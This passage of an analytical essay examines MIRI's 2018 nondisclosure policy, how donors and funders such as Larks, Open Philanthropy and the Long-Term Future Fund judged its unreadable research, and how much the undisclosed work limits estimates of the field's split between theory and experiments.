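MIRI gave the size of its research team in these years but did not say how many researchers worked on each programme. In 2020 it wrote that the new directions were its "largest focus", while it ran many other programmes in parallel. Most of the team could have been working on the new directions, or well under half if the rest were spread thinly across the other programmes.

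MIRI's hiring suggests the higher end. In 2018, it was recruiting engineers much faster than agent foundations researchers, and the engineers did not need a doctorate, machine learning experience or previous research. Among the 2019 recruits, Jeremy Schlatter had been a software engineer at Google and OpenAI, and Rafe Kennedy had worked at a data science startup. But not everyone MIRI hired went into secret work, since Hubinger, another 2019 recruit, openly described his project on inner alignment.

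Edward Kmett, MIRI's best-known engineer, also worked partly outside the secret programme. MIRI (2018) introduced him as the person who popularised lenses, which let programs reach and change parts of large data structures. He maintained a large share of the libraries that other Haskell programmers rely on. These include tools for automatic differentiation, a calculation that gradient descent needs and part of the technology MIRI hoped to replace.

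About 16 months into the job, Kmett wrote on LessWrong that he worked "around the edges" of MIRI's research. He looked for nearby obstacles he could remove, and sometimes helped privately when a project came close to something he knew about. Some of his own projects couldn't be done in secret because he needed much more outside feedback. MIRI credited him with giving its engineering projects some practical grounding after he moved to Berkeley in 2019. His pay, which was 7% of MIRI's spending that year, therefore can't all be counted as spending on secret research.

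### From steady progress to failure

In December 2019 Soares reported "steady progress" on the new directions, though it was slower than he had expected. He felt a little less confused each week. Separate pieces of theory kept turning out to be the same, and the theory became simpler. For example, three seemingly unrelated problems were all found to be manageable with order theory, the branch of mathematics that studies ways of ranking things, including rankings in which some pairs can't be compared.

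He was disappointed, however, to have spent so much time clearing up his own thinking, and had expected more exciting results by then. He thought they would come reasonably soon, and MIRI was confident enough to plan on hiring about ten more research staff by the end of 2021. Larks gave little weight to the report of slow progress, arguing that organisations' accounts of themselves vary mostly with how much they like to promote themselves, but in hindsight that report was the more informative part of the update.

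A year later Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed". He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He was unsure whether it had failed because of how MIRI carried out the research, the difficulty of the subject, or the underlying theory.

If MIRI carried out a sound plan badly, another team might succeed with the same ideas. If the subject was just very hard, the work might still pay off with more time. If the theory was wrong, the money bought at best the knowledge that one approach doesn't work. Outsiders, who haven't seen the theory or the programs, can't tell which explanation is right, and neither could Soares.

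He reached this verdict partly because he thought AGI might be close enough that research going this slowly was no better than none, so MIRI should move to something with a real chance of producing results in time. MIRI added that many of its staff, including Soares, still had some hope for the theory, and that a few would try to rescue the work. Others moved to different experiments or left. In that month's newsletter, MIRI described the outcome more mildly as "less concrete progress than we expected" and said it had decided to scale back the work.

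MIRI's leaders remained pessimistic about most other alignment proposals and expected their next project to be just as different from the work popular elsewhere. MIRI also continued its research on agent foundations. That year Garrabrant presented a framework in which the boundary between an agent and its surroundings depends on how one divides up the world, and Kosoy and Alex Appel developed a theory of reasoning for agents whose hypotheses may all be false.

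In its 2020 update, MIRI wrote that the bulk of its other research was also nondisclosed by default, so Larks's broad reading of the 2018 announcement was more accurate than a narrow one. MIRI also warned that its public work was generally "unrepresentative of our research as a whole". Although the papers and posts from these years are good evidence of what their authors were doing, they are therefore a poor guide to MIRI's overall research.

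### After 2020

None of the papers MIRI had listed by June 2026 has a title that matches the new directions. The list has one paper for 2020, two for 2021 and none for 2022 or 2023. The 2020 paper, by Hubinger, compares 11 proposals for building safe AI. The two from 2021, which Garrabrant wrote or co-wrote, are on agent foundations. Pieces of the secret work may have come out in a less recognisable form, such as general-purpose code or an idea in a forum post. But a programming library alone would reveal little about the theory it was meant to test.

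It is also unclear whether the policy is still in force. The original rule had no end date, and MIRI neither renewed nor withdrew it in the strategy it published in 2024. In a later discussion of MIRI's communications, a staff member said that MIRI had been bad at describing its research partly because it was, or had been, deliberately keeping the work secret. This wording suggests that even people at MIRI found the policy's status hard to state.

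By then the question mattered less, because research was no longer MIRI's main activity. In 2021 and 2022 it had looked for better plans, written up its general views on AI risk, and supported both the 2017 programme and agent foundations on a smaller scale. The agent foundations team stayed the same size, and MIRI didn't try to expand it. In 2023 MIRI decided to put policy and communications first, and its main goal became an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans.

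Malo Bourgon, who had become MIRI's chief executive, gave two reasons. MIRI had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and the public and politicians had responded better than it expected to warnings about extinction, especially after the release of ChatGPT. MIRI still meant to fund some alignment research, but Soares and Yudkowsky had come to believe that people at their present level of intelligence should not attempt it. They thought humanity should first find ways to make people smarter, then leave alignment to those smarter people.

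Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, disagreed in a footnote to the same post. She thought research was MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term, and wanted it to hire more empirical researchers and aim their work at regulators and AI companies.

MIRI kept publishing, but on different subjects. MIRI (2024) reported that it was setting up several new teams under the new strategy. One of them, the Technical Governance Team, produced MIRI's research agenda on AI governance. The list has seven papers for 2024 and 2025, more than for the previous four years combined, on subjects including tests for dangerous capabilities, ways to verify a treaty on AI, and how much computing power it takes to invent better algorithms. None continues the work on agent foundations or the search for a replacement for gradient descent.

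## How donors judged research they could not read

MIRI announced its nondisclosure policy in late November 2018, when many donors were deciding on their year-end donations. Several donors and fund managers publicly explained their decisions, which required them to judge MIRI's research without having read most of it.

### Larks's reviews

Larks made the most systematic attempt. Each year Larks read what every AI safety organisation had published, judged the work's value, and compared that with the organisation's budget to estimate roughly what a donation bought on average. Larks also estimated how urgently each organisation needed money by dividing its cash and promised grants by its next budget, after subtracting funding already committed for that year.

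Larks concentrated on papers because they are easier to assess than outreach, and because good technical work seemed the most likely way to persuade AI researchers. Larks acknowledged that this favours established organisations, since most of a new group's value lies in the future. Larks thought people who know a young group well should fund it at first, and that strangers could start giving once it had a record to examine.

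Donors can't reliably judge an organisation by comparing its papers with its budget if it withholds papers. Dividing MIRI's spending by the number of papers on its publications list gives about $56,000 per paper in 2014 and $1.8M in 2018. MIRI's researchers may have become much less productive, or they may have kept far more of their work private, and a donor can't tell which from these figures. Although MIRI was one of the oldest organisations in the field, donors now had to treat it like a startup and rely on people with inside knowledge.

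### Paying for secrets

Larks sympathised with the reasons for secrecy. If safe AI requires some dangerous research, somebody has to do it, and Larks couldn't name anyone clearly better suited than MIRI. Refusing to fund secret work also gives researchers a financial reason to reveal dangerous ideas, but donors who fund anyone claiming to do important secret work will eventually fund a charlatan.

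Larks listed other possible reasons for MIRI's silence. MIRI might have failed to produce anything publishable, its researchers might enjoy believing that they had exciting secrets, or they might be doing something bad and not want to get caught. In the review of 2019, Larks added that the researchers seemed intelligent, which suggested that they at least believed in the work, but that talented, reclusive teams have often spent years on pointless projects. Larks had no evidence that any of these possibilities was true of MIRI, but outsiders could not rule them out because they would see the same silence in every case.

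Larks had given to MIRI for many years because hardly anyone else could replace its work. Larks stopped in 2018, unable to donate "in good faith" given the lack of disclosure. The second reason was that MIRI already had a large budget and about a year and a half of expenses in reserve, when Larks generally thought one year was plenty. MIRI might therefore have lost this donation even if it had published everything.

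Larks gave to CHAI and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute instead, and planned to start paying individual researchers for useful work they had already done. Paying afterwards requires much less trust, but only if the researcher can show the work to the donor.

Most donors don't seem to have reacted as Larks did, at least at first. MIRI's year-end fundraiser just after the announcement had almost as many donors as the previous one.

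### The replies

Larks repeated the criticism in the 2019 review, and several people responded on LessWrong. One reader thought the policy was bad for public discussion and recruitment, but didn't worry that MIRI would abuse it. The reader was amused that Larks feared both that MIRI had no good research and that it was hiding the field's best research. The fears are compatible, because Larks didn't know which was true and either would be bad.

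The same reader's stronger argument was that few people had checked MIRI's work when it was open. MIRI had written a batch of formal papers for the 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, and the reader recalled that hardly anyone read or built on them. Paul Christiano and a few others did engage with MIRI's ideas in those years, but Christiano mostly responded that he didn't see why the approach would work. The reader had also tried to follow the early research, considered most of that time wasted, and was content to wait three or four years for a good explanation.

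Another participant pointed out that Open Philanthropy had evaluated the research and then given MIRI a large grant because it liked the logical induction paper. The reply was that Open Philanthropy had thought poorly of MIRI's earlier results, so MIRI should write up at least a few clear results over the next few years. This supports much of Larks's case, since an outside funder became more favourable only once it had a good paper to read.

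The reader relied heavily on MIRI's annual reports on itself, and feared learning after five years that MIRI had long considered the research doomed. About a year later, Nate Soares announced that the main project had largely failed. MIRI's admission is a reason to trust its reports, but a donor who relied on them in December 2019 would have given money based on a claim of "steady progress".

A researcher whose work MIRI funded proposed that donors judge an organisation by its public output alone, without ruling it out for keeping secrets. On this view, secret research resembles management costs, which donors accept if the rest of the work is good enough. The rule is fair and doesn't reward claims that donors can't check. MIRI would have scored low under it in 2018, because its public output would have had to justify its whole budget.

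### Trusting the people

A donor can also judge the researchers instead of the research. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz partly did this when he gave MIRI $10,000 in December 2017, almost a year before it announced the policy. He considered MIRI the best place to donate by a wide margin. He knew Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky personally and trusted them to do what they thought best for the world. He also credited MIRI with understanding from the beginning that alignment was hard and would take new ideas. Some of his information was private, and he told readers only that it favoured MIRI on balance.

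Mowshowitz was open about his biases. Most of his friends belonged to the community that had grown up around Yudkowsky's writing, he had met his wife through it, and he had once run a strategy meeting for MIRI. He thought a small donor's gift mattered more as a signal of the donor's beliefs than for what it paid for.

Mowshowitz's trust in the character of the people at MIRI is good evidence against the suspicion that MIRI was hiding something bad. It is weaker evidence against the suspicion that MIRI had nothing to publish, because honest and brilliant people often fail at research. Mowshowitz had also read many of MIRI's recent papers and found them excellent, and he valued functional decision theory even more than logical induction. Later donors could share his opinion of the people, but they couldn't judge the new research directions in the same way.

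A commenter on his post argued that donors tend to underfund groups like MIRI. Donors who don't know what will work prefer to support the field in general, which can't easily turn out to be a mistake, whereas MIRI's plan was specific enough to be wrong. That is a good reason to fund unusual plans, but it is much harder to apply once outsiders can't examine them.

### The outside review of 2016

Open Philanthropy had much more information when it considered its first grant to MIRI. It asked for noteworthy results from the previous 18 months, and MIRI sent five. The selection favoured work by newer staff, because Open Philanthropy wanted to know what further hires might contribute. Four of the results were about logical uncertainty, and the fifth was *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*.

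Open Philanthropy had four technical advisers, Christiano, Dario Amodei, Jacob Steinhardt and Christopher Olah, and two of them reviewed each of the four written results. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student served as outside reviewers, one or two per paper. Daniel Dewey, who managed Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk, also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda. Finally, the staff and advisers met for a day to compare their impressions.

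Open Philanthropy summarised the discussion by comparing the five results, in both quantity and quality, to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. MIRI spent around $2.5M in 18 months at that time, though these results were only part of its work. The reviewers were lukewarm overall, but the outside reviewer of *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* thought relatively few computer scientists could have written it.

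The review was a weaker test of progress than the effort put into it suggests. MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made progress, the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without far more discussion than they had time for. If MIRI was right, Open Philanthropy could learn little from a lukewarm verdict, but it saw no compelling alternative to the review. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, Soares (2016) still called the reviews a very valuable record of how experts responded to the work.

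The reviewers also could not determine the value of the research by reading it. The advisers agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. That is mostly a judgement about how AI will develop, so someone with a different forecast could read the same papers and reach a different conclusion.

### Insiders who vouch for the work

Larks suggested that major donors could read the secret research and vouch for it to everyone else. Larks did not know of any such arrangement at MIRI, but allowed that one might already exist in secret.

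Open Philanthropy had tried something similar on a small scale in 2016. One of the five results was logical induction, which MIRI hadn't yet written up and wanted to keep confidential. No outside reviewer saw it, but MIRI presented it to Dewey and Christiano, who each wrote a review for Open Philanthropy.

MIRI considered this result more impressive than its older work. But Open Philanthropy decided to remain quite uncertain until MIRI had written the result up and there had been time to study it properly, and it made only the small grant. It made the larger grant in 2017, only after MIRI had published the paper and the favourable review had arrived. Before that review, Open Philanthropy had found nobody with comparable qualifications who was as excited about MIRI's technical research as the reviewer was.

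This is only one case, and Open Philanthropy didn't publish Dewey's and Christiano's reviews of the result, but the case suggests a weakness in relying on insiders. MIRI chose to show the work to two people, and neither was the reader who later changed the outcome. An institute that keeps its work secret has to guess in advance who will appreciate it, and may miss people a published paper would have reached.

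Insiders may also be too close to the people they judge. Christiano had collaborated with MIRI, and Open Philanthropy avoided older papers partly because he might have worked on them. Larks found Open Philanthropy's disclosures about the 2016 grant painful to read, and would have preferred that analysts not share houses with the people they assess or date their coworkers. This problem would be hard to avoid, because MIRI would probably have shown its secrets only to people it already knew and trusted.

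Vouching mattered more because Open Philanthropy aimed to pay for only about half of MIRI's budget. Larks disliked this practice in general, since other donors then had to either investigate the charity themselves or let good work go unfunded. Under the nondisclosure policy, MIRI had to raise the rest of its budget from people who couldn't investigate most of its research. MIRI later expected Open Philanthropy's grants to cover roughly 60% of its 2020 and 2021 budgets, which left a somewhat smaller share for other donors.

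### What the funders wrote from 2018 to 2020

In their published explanations from these years, none of the funders mentions having seen undisclosed research. Some of the grants hardly depended on an assessment of research.

Nick Beckstead, who had led Open Philanthropy's investigation in 2016, was also the departing manager of the Long-Term Future Fund in mid-2018. He recommended a $489,000 grant to MIRI that, according to MIRI (2018), was chiefly for organisational improvements. The fund's *July 2018* (2018) describes the grants in that round as roughly proportional to each organisation's staff numbers. New managers made the fund's next grants on 30 November, eight days after MIRI's announcement, and MIRI again received one. The fund's *November 2018* (2018) explains that the managers had used a very short application process and lacked the time to evaluate many promising applications.

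In the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019), Oliver Habryka gave fuller reasons for a $50,000 grant to MIRI. He thought MIRI was making real progress, though he wasn't confident how quickly. His example was logical induction, a result then almost three years old. He also admired MIRI's programmers and operations staff. Because its core researchers had worked on alignment when it brought them neither money nor status, he expected them to make good decisions even when he couldn't understand their reasons. He kept the grant small because MIRI was already well funded.

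Habryka also gave MIRI credit for having the support of Open Philanthropy and other funders he trusted. This is reasonable if those funders knew more than he did. But *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* (2019) warns that Open Philanthropy wasn't vetting or overseeing grantees like MIRI as closely as it would have liked, and that individual donors sometimes believed its investigations were deeper than they were.

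Open Philanthropy tried to improve its judgements by using a committee of staff and trusted outside advisers who knew the organisations. The members read material that the organisations submitted and met to discuss it. Each then proposed how to divide a fixed budget, with the option of saving some of it, and Open Philanthropy averaged the proposals. In *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*, Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons of supporting MIRI much as before, and that the committee's judgements had set the amount. It gave nearly the same explanation for its much larger grant in 2020.

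The committee may have seen secret work. Open Philanthropy didn't describe the material that MIRI submitted, and it didn't mention the nondisclosure policy in either explanation. But if the members had read the research and been impressed, saying so would have been very useful to MIRI's other donors without revealing anything dangerous. The members are at least as likely to have relied on their existing opinion of MIRI. In either case, an average of several people's proposed budgets doesn't show what any of them thought of the research.

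Helen Toner addressed the problem most directly in the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2020* report, where she explained a $100,000 grant to MIRI. She called MIRI hard to evaluate because its public work didn't fit neatly into an existing discipline, the case for it depended on guesses about how AI would develop, and much of its research was private. She relied on the team's record, some recent hires, and signs that established outside reviewers rated its work highly. Her main example of such a sign was that *The Journal of Philosophy* had accepted a decision theory paper. The acceptance is good evidence that MIRI's researchers could do rigorous philosophy, but it says little about whether its engineers were close to replacing gradient descent.

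In the same round, the fund supported Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that regularly published its results. Matt Wage, another of the fund's managers, gave this openness as a reason for the grant. He expected that people would be able to see whether the research was good, which would help the organisation improve and help donors decide when to stop giving. Donors to MIRI had no comparable way to judge whether their money was well spent, and had to wait for MIRI to tell them.

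In their explanations from 2018 to 2020, funders did not estimate how much research MIRI produced, even as roughly as in the 2016 comparison with a graduate student. Their comments on quality concerned older or published work and the abilities of the staff. They said even less about the type of research. For the 2019 grant, Open Philanthropy listed alignment research, a summer fellowship, workshops and internships, without dividing the research into theory, software and experiments. In 2016, anyone could tell from the titles of the papers under review that MIRI was doing mathematical logic. A donor who read every funder's statement in 2020 would have learned that MIRI employed good programmers but not what software they were writing.

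## What can be measured when part of the work is undisclosed

MIRI kept its results secret but not its budget or staff size, so people who can't read its research can still estimate how the field divided its effort between theory and experiments. How much the secrecy affects the estimate depends on whether it is based on money, researchers' time or papers.

### Money, time and papers

Money is the easiest of the three to count. MIRI's tax returns include the cost of its unpublished work, so the spending count is complete, but somebody has to guess what type of research the money funded. Farquhar's field totals, which AI Impacts reposted, don't show this even for organisations that published everything. He sorted projects by reading grant abstracts and websites, and his category of technical research contains both proofs and experiments. He considered funding only a "moderate proxy" for the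 effort going into different approaches.

Researchers' time is closer than spending to what people mean by effort, because it doesn't count one highly paid engineer as three mathematicians. A headcount also includes everyone doing secret work. By the rough count for 2018, MIRI had 21% to 29% of the field's safety researchers and about 20% of its money. But a headcount doesn't show how each person spent their time. If Jessica Taylor remembers correctly that MIRI told researchers not to ask each other about their projects, even a colleague might not have known in 2017.

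Papers are the best evidence of the type of research done, because a reader can see whether each one contains a proof or an experiment. But a count of papers leaves out undisclosed work, so a reader can't tell from MIRI's rising cost per published paper whether its researchers became less productive or withheld more of their work.

### The limit on the error for money

Although nobody outside MIRI knows what type of research the hidden money bought, there is a limit to how much difference it can make. Let s be MIRI's share of the field's spending and u the undisclosed fraction, the part of MIRI's research spending that paid for work it never made public. Undisclosed work then took s × u of all the money in the field. Let K be the share of the field's money that went to theory outside this undisclosed work, and x the fraction of the undisclosed work that was theoretical. Then:

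theory's share of field spending = K + (s × u × x)

Since x is between 0 and 1, theory's share is between K and K + (s × u), so the secrecy makes it uncertain by at most s × u.

Suppose MIRI had 20% of the field's money and never disclosed 70% of its research. The undisclosed research could then add at most 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.14, or 14 percentage points, to theory's share of the field's spending. If all other theoretical work took 40% of the money, theory's true share was between 40% and 54%. An estimate of 47% would be off by at most seven points.

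The formula assumes that MIRI's spending on rent and office staff counts toward the research it supported, so that 70% of the research accounts for 70% of the whole budget. The limit also depends on which spending total is used. MIRI's share of technical spending was about 30% in 2019, so with the same 70% undisclosed, theory's share of technical spending would be uncertain by 21 percentage points.

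If at least a fraction a of the hidden work is known to be theoretical and at least a fraction b is known not to be, the range narrows to s × u × (1 − a − b). In the example, learning that at least half of the hidden work was theoretical would narrow the range from 14 points to seven.

The limit covers only the error that comes from MIRI's secrecy. There is still uncertainty about the other organizations, because K is an estimate that would require classifying the work of CHAI, FHI and the companies.

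### Why no such limit exists for papers

The number of unpublished results has no visible upper limit, unlike hidden spending, which is limited by the budget. Suppose the field published 100 papers in some year and 40 were theoretical. If MIRI was also holding back ten papers' worth of results, theory's true share was between 36% and 45%, depending on how many of those were theoretical. If it was holding back 100, theory's share could have been anything from 20% to 70%. The gap between the lowest and highest possible shares is h / (n + h), where n is the number of published papers and h the number of hidden ones, and it approaches 100 percentage points as h grows.

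Estimating h from the budget requires assuming a constant rate of output per dollar, which nobody can check. At the 2014 to 2016 rate of about $0.1M a paper, MIRI's spending in 2018 and 2019 would have paid for about 96 papers. MIRI lists five, so perhaps 91 are missing. That estimate is probably far too high, because most of MIRI's new recruits were engineers who wrote programs, and each employee cost more than before. It isn't a strict upper limit, though, since a team can become more productive.

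One also can't estimate MIRI's total work by scaling up its public work, because MIRI's choice of what to release depended on the kind of work. All five papers listed for 2018 and 2019 are theoretical, so scaling up from them would count the whole $9.7M that MIRI spent in those years as spending on theory. If an institute runs ten mathematical projects and ten software projects and releases five of the mathematical ones, its public record is 100% mathematics. Releasing the other five mathematical projects would double the sample without making it more accurate.

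MIRI warned readers in 2020 that its public work was unrepresentative. The highlights its researchers chose that year fit the warning, since almost none of them resemble the software work that had been MIRI's largest focus. Abram Demski picked two posts on rethinking utility and probability, a research agenda, and an argument about decision theory. Evan Hubinger picked a comparison of alignment proposals and several posts on how such proposals relate to computational complexity, the study of how much computation it takes to solve a problem.

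### How much is uncertain in each year

Applying the limit to real years requires a value for u, which MIRI never published. Its 2020 update allows a rough minimum for the later years. In it, MIRI described the new research directions as its largest focus and said that the bulk of its other research was also nondisclosed by default. Let d be the fraction of MIRI's research that went into the new directions. If MIRI disclosed none of that work and kept more than half of the rest internal, then u was more than d + (1 − d)/2. That is more than 60% if d was 20%, 70% if d was 40%, and 80% if d was 60%.

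MIRI's description still doesn't measure u, because "nondisclosed by default" allows for later exceptions and MIRI was describing the previous few years, not 2018 or 2019 specifically. But the description would be hard to reconcile with a u much below half.

From 2014 to 2016, u must have been small, since MIRI held back little apart from unfinished work. In 2017 it withheld many results, but most of the engineers it planned to hire had not yet arrived. The table's ranges for u are assumptions based on that history, and the shares are the central estimates.

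| Year | MIRI's share (s) | Assumed undisclosed fraction (u) | Uncertainty in theory's share (s × u) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 54% | 0–10% | 0–5 points |
| 2015 | 50% | 0–10% | 0–5 points |
| 2016 | 27% | 0–10% | 0–3 points |
| 2017 | 20% | 20–50% | 4–10 points |
| 2018 | 20% | 60–90% | 12–18 points |
| 2019 | 25% | 60–90% | 15–22 points |

MIRI was most open about its research when its share of AI safety spending was largest. In 2014 and 2015, it accounted for about half of that spending, and almost all of its research from those years is on record. The complaint that the field neglected experiments is therefore easy to check for that period, regardless of the 2018 policy.

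On these assumptions, undisclosed work would have cost between $6M and $10M over the six years, or 10% to 16% of the field's spending. At least 85% of the undisclosed spending would have been in 2018 and 2019.

In 2019, the size of the field matters even more than u, the fraction of MIRI's research that was undisclosed. MIRI's share of spending that year could have been anywhere from 17% to 42%, so if 70% of its research was undisclosed, the uncertainty would be 12 to 29 percentage points.

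### Whether the hidden software was theory

If MIRI opened its archive and it was full of Haskell programs written to test ideas about optimisation, people could still disagree about whether to call the work theoretical or empirical.

MIRI's new research directions could be counted as theory because of their purpose. Nate Soares described them as "quite contiguous" with MIRI's agent foundations work, and he judged a result by how much confusion it removed, not by what the program could do. A mathematician who checks a thousand cases by computer before attempting a proof is still doing mathematics. Likewise, a program whose only lasting result is a better definition of optimisation has contributed to theory.

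On the other hand, a researcher who runs a program and sees it behave differently than expected has learned something from observation, as an experimenter does. MIRI built its tools for this kind of testing, and Soares wanted recruits who hoped to see confusions attacked with "software and experimentation in a manner that yields theoretical satisfaction", a phrase either side could cite because it mentions both experiment and theory.

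The third option is to classify such programs separately, as neither theory nor experiment. Running a program on some cases doesn't prove anything about the rest, so the results lack the certainty of a theorem. They also provide no direct evidence about how trained neural networks behave, which is what people who ask for more experiments usually want to know. As far as anyone can tell from the outline MIRI gave, a separate class seems the best choice for most of the work.

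But some of the software might not belong in the third class. A program whose types amount to a proof is theoretical even though an engineer wrote it. MIRI was also looking for a replacement for gradient descent. If it had tested one by fitting a system to data, it would have trained a machine-learning system, and the test would have been empirical by any definition. Soares warned that the algorithms would not be sorting cat pictures any time soon, which suggests that MIRI was some way from such a test in 2018.

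Extending the hypothetical example gives a rough idea of how much the choice of definition matters. Suppose again that MIRI has 20% of the field's money, and that it spends 40% of its budget on unpublished software, 30% on other unpublished research and 30% on published theory. These amount to 8%, 6% and 6% of the field's spending. Leaving strategy and outreach aside, suppose the remaining 80% of the field's spending is made up of 32% for theory and 48% for experiments on machine-learning systems. The 6% that MIRI spends on other unpublished research could be for theory or experiments.

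| How one classes the software | Theory | Machine-learning experiments or other empirical work | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical | 46–52% | 48–54% | 0% |
| Empirical | 38–44% | 56–62% | 0% |
| A third class | 38–44% | 48–54% | 8% |

Under any one definition, the remaining uncertainty is six points, compared with 14 when the type of all the hidden work was unknown. The other eight points come from the choice of definition, so full disclosure would not remove them.

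The table also separates two complaints that people often treat as one: that the field did too little experimental work on machine-learning systems, and that it did too much theory. The first and third rows give different answers on theory but the same answer on experimental work, because a Haskell program is not a machine-learning experiment whether or not it is theory. MIRI's secrecy therefore matters less to the complaint about experiments, which is also the more common one.

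MIRI's undisclosed research matters even less if it included few experiments on neural networks. Soares wrote in 2018 that MIRI was "not particularly focused on deep neural networks", and no later account of its work contradicts him. If such experiments made up at most a tenth of the undisclosed research, they took at most 1.4% of the field's money in the example, so leaving them out could hardly change an estimate of how much the field spent on experiments.

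### What the published counts of papers contain

Several groups have counted AI safety papers, usually sorting them by subject, not by whether they contain proofs or experiments. The most useful count for this period is Riedel and Deibel's *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (2020), a public database built partly to help donors assess organisations. "TAI" stands for transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly. Riedel and Deibel aimed to include nearly all the formal research that 17 organisations with a safety focus had produced since 2016, which came to about 360 items. They also added about 570 other items, including blog posts, older work and papers from elsewhere, but did not try to cover these completely.

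The database includes a paper only if concern about transformative AI motivated it. It leaves out papers that their authors would probably have written anyway, including most research on the reliability of current systems. It divides the rest into technical safety and "meta" safety, which covers forecasting, governance and similar subjects. Agent foundations, decision theory and the robustness of neural networks all count as technical, so the database can't directly show how much of the field's output was theoretical, although someone could sort the technical papers by hand to find out.

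Riedel and Deibel's database of AI safety research lists 73 formal technical papers from safety organisations for 2019, and 92 from all sources. They named CHAI, FHI, DeepMind and OpenAI as the largest contributors to technical research. They did not name MIRI, although it probably spent more on technical safety research that year than any other nonprofit. If the 73 papers include all three that MIRI lists for 2019, MIRI produced 4% of them with about 30% of technical spending.

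Even that comparison makes the method look better than it is, because the result depends on how one counts joint work. Riedel and Deibel divided the credit for a paper equally among the organisations associated with it. *Risks from Learned Optimization* had authors from MIRI, FHI and OpenAI, so each organisation would get a third of the credit, regardless of who did most of the writing.

The dates can also mislead, because the database lists an unpublished manuscript under the year it first appeared, then moves it to the year a journal publishes it. *Cheating Death in Damascus* was available by 2017 but is listed under 2020. Apart from blog posts, every MIRI item listed under 2020 was an older paper that had been moved this way.

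Riedel and Deibel warned that MIRI no longer published by default, but they did not try to estimate the missing work. That was sensible, because they could not have worked out how many papers to add from a budget or headcount. They also called the drawbacks of measuring research by papers or citations "massive". Their own figures were another reason for caution. Formal technical papers from the safety organisations fell from 73 in 2019 to 50 in 2020, and Riedel and Deibel could not explain why. The total fell much less, from 92 to 82, when they included papers from everyone else.

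In *Researching Alignment Research*, Kirchner, Smith, Thibodeau and colleagues (2022) collected articles from the Alignment Forum, a website where safety researchers post their work, and from arXiv, where AI researchers usually post papers before peer review. They used a language model to turn each title and abstract into a list of numbers, so that similar texts got similar numbers, and a standard algorithm to split the articles into five groups. After skimming the articles, they labelled the groups agent alignment, alignment foundations, tool alignment, AI governance and value alignment.

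Alignment foundations is the group closest to MIRI's public research, but it isn't the same as theoretical work, because the algorithm grouped articles by the topic of their summaries. It could easily have put a proof about trial-and-error learning and an experiment on the same subject together in agent alignment.

In the study, most articles on alignment foundations appeared on the forum, while the more applied groups relied more on formal papers. A count of formal papers will therefore miss a good deal of theory even when no research is kept secret. Riedel and Deibel left web posts out of their main analysis because their coverage of them was haphazard, and 106 of the 358 web items they had collected came from the Alignment Forum. Adding the posts could overstate the amount of theory, since a typical post contains less research than a typical paper. Six people in the study had each written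 more than 60 articles, so the totals partly depend on how often a few researchers posted.

Kirchner and colleagues also acknowledged that some important topics might have left no documents because researchers considered them dangerous, and that counting articles favours questions that are easy to write about. Both biases affect MIRI. Formal papers seemed to have declined in recent years, which the team found suspicious, so they trained a program to recognise alignment papers and used it to search for ones they had missed. Once they added these, the data showed rapid growth instead. This method works only for papers that are online.

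*AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) likewise counted publications by subfield, from 1985 to 2019. It noted that MIRI's decision not to publish might explain the low numbers for some topics. A count can make a topic look neglected when the people who care most about it have just stopped publishing. Funders who used such a count to find gaps might pay others to repeat MIRI's work.

A larger collection of articles gives a much better picture of what universities publish, but it can't include results that MIRI never wrote up. This limit applies even to ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which draws on a collection of hundreds of millions of articles and finds that safety research was growing fast up to the end of 2023 but was still a tiny part of AI research.

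### Research that companies kept internal

MIRI was unusual in making nondisclosure a general rule, but companies also withheld some of their work. The clearest evidence from the period is OpenAI's 2018 charter, which Clark (2018) described to Congress that April as recently published. OpenAI wrote that it was then publishing "most" of its AI research, and that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing in the future.

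In the same sentence, OpenAI predicted that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. The charter is therefore evidence that OpenAI expected to withhold more of its work on making AI powerful, but not necessarily more of its safety research. The two are hard to separate. A method for training a system on human preferences, for example, can make it both safer and more useful, so a company could have reasons both to publish it and to withhold it.

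*On closed-door AI safety research*, a later essay, suggests that companies keep most of their unpublished safety research internal for ordinary reasons, such as the time it takes to write a paper or the small size of the improvement. It also warns of "safety hoarding", in which a laboratory delays releasing an important result because it has an incentive to keep it private. The essay does not estimate how much research this affects.

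Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, tried to allow for unpublished work in a different way. They sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 into nine approaches to safety. Because a company might hide some work to keep attackers from learning how its defences operate, they also considered how much reason companies would have to pursue each approach, whether or not they published the results. This can suggest where there is hidden work, but not how much. Applied to MIRI, the same method would point to the new research directions, which MIRI's announcement had already revealed.

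The s × u limit extends to companies because undisclosed spending can be added up across organisations. In the middle estimate for 2019, companies accounted for about a third of the field's spending. If they never disclosed a quarter of their safety research, a figure chosen only for illustration, that would add eight percentage points to the uncertainty. MIRI would contribute 17 or 18 points if 70% of its work were undisclosed.

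It is easier to guess what kind of hidden work the companies did, since they employed safety researchers largely to work with machine-learning systems. It can't all have been experimental, because Jan Leike, Laurent Orseau and Shane Legg of DeepMind wrote a mathematical paper with Stuart Armstrong about when a system can manipulate the process by which it learns its goals. But if at least three-quarters of the companies' hidden research was experimental, their eight points shrink to two. The main unknown for the companies is therefore how much they spent, whereas MIRI's budget is public and the main unknown is what its researchers did with it.
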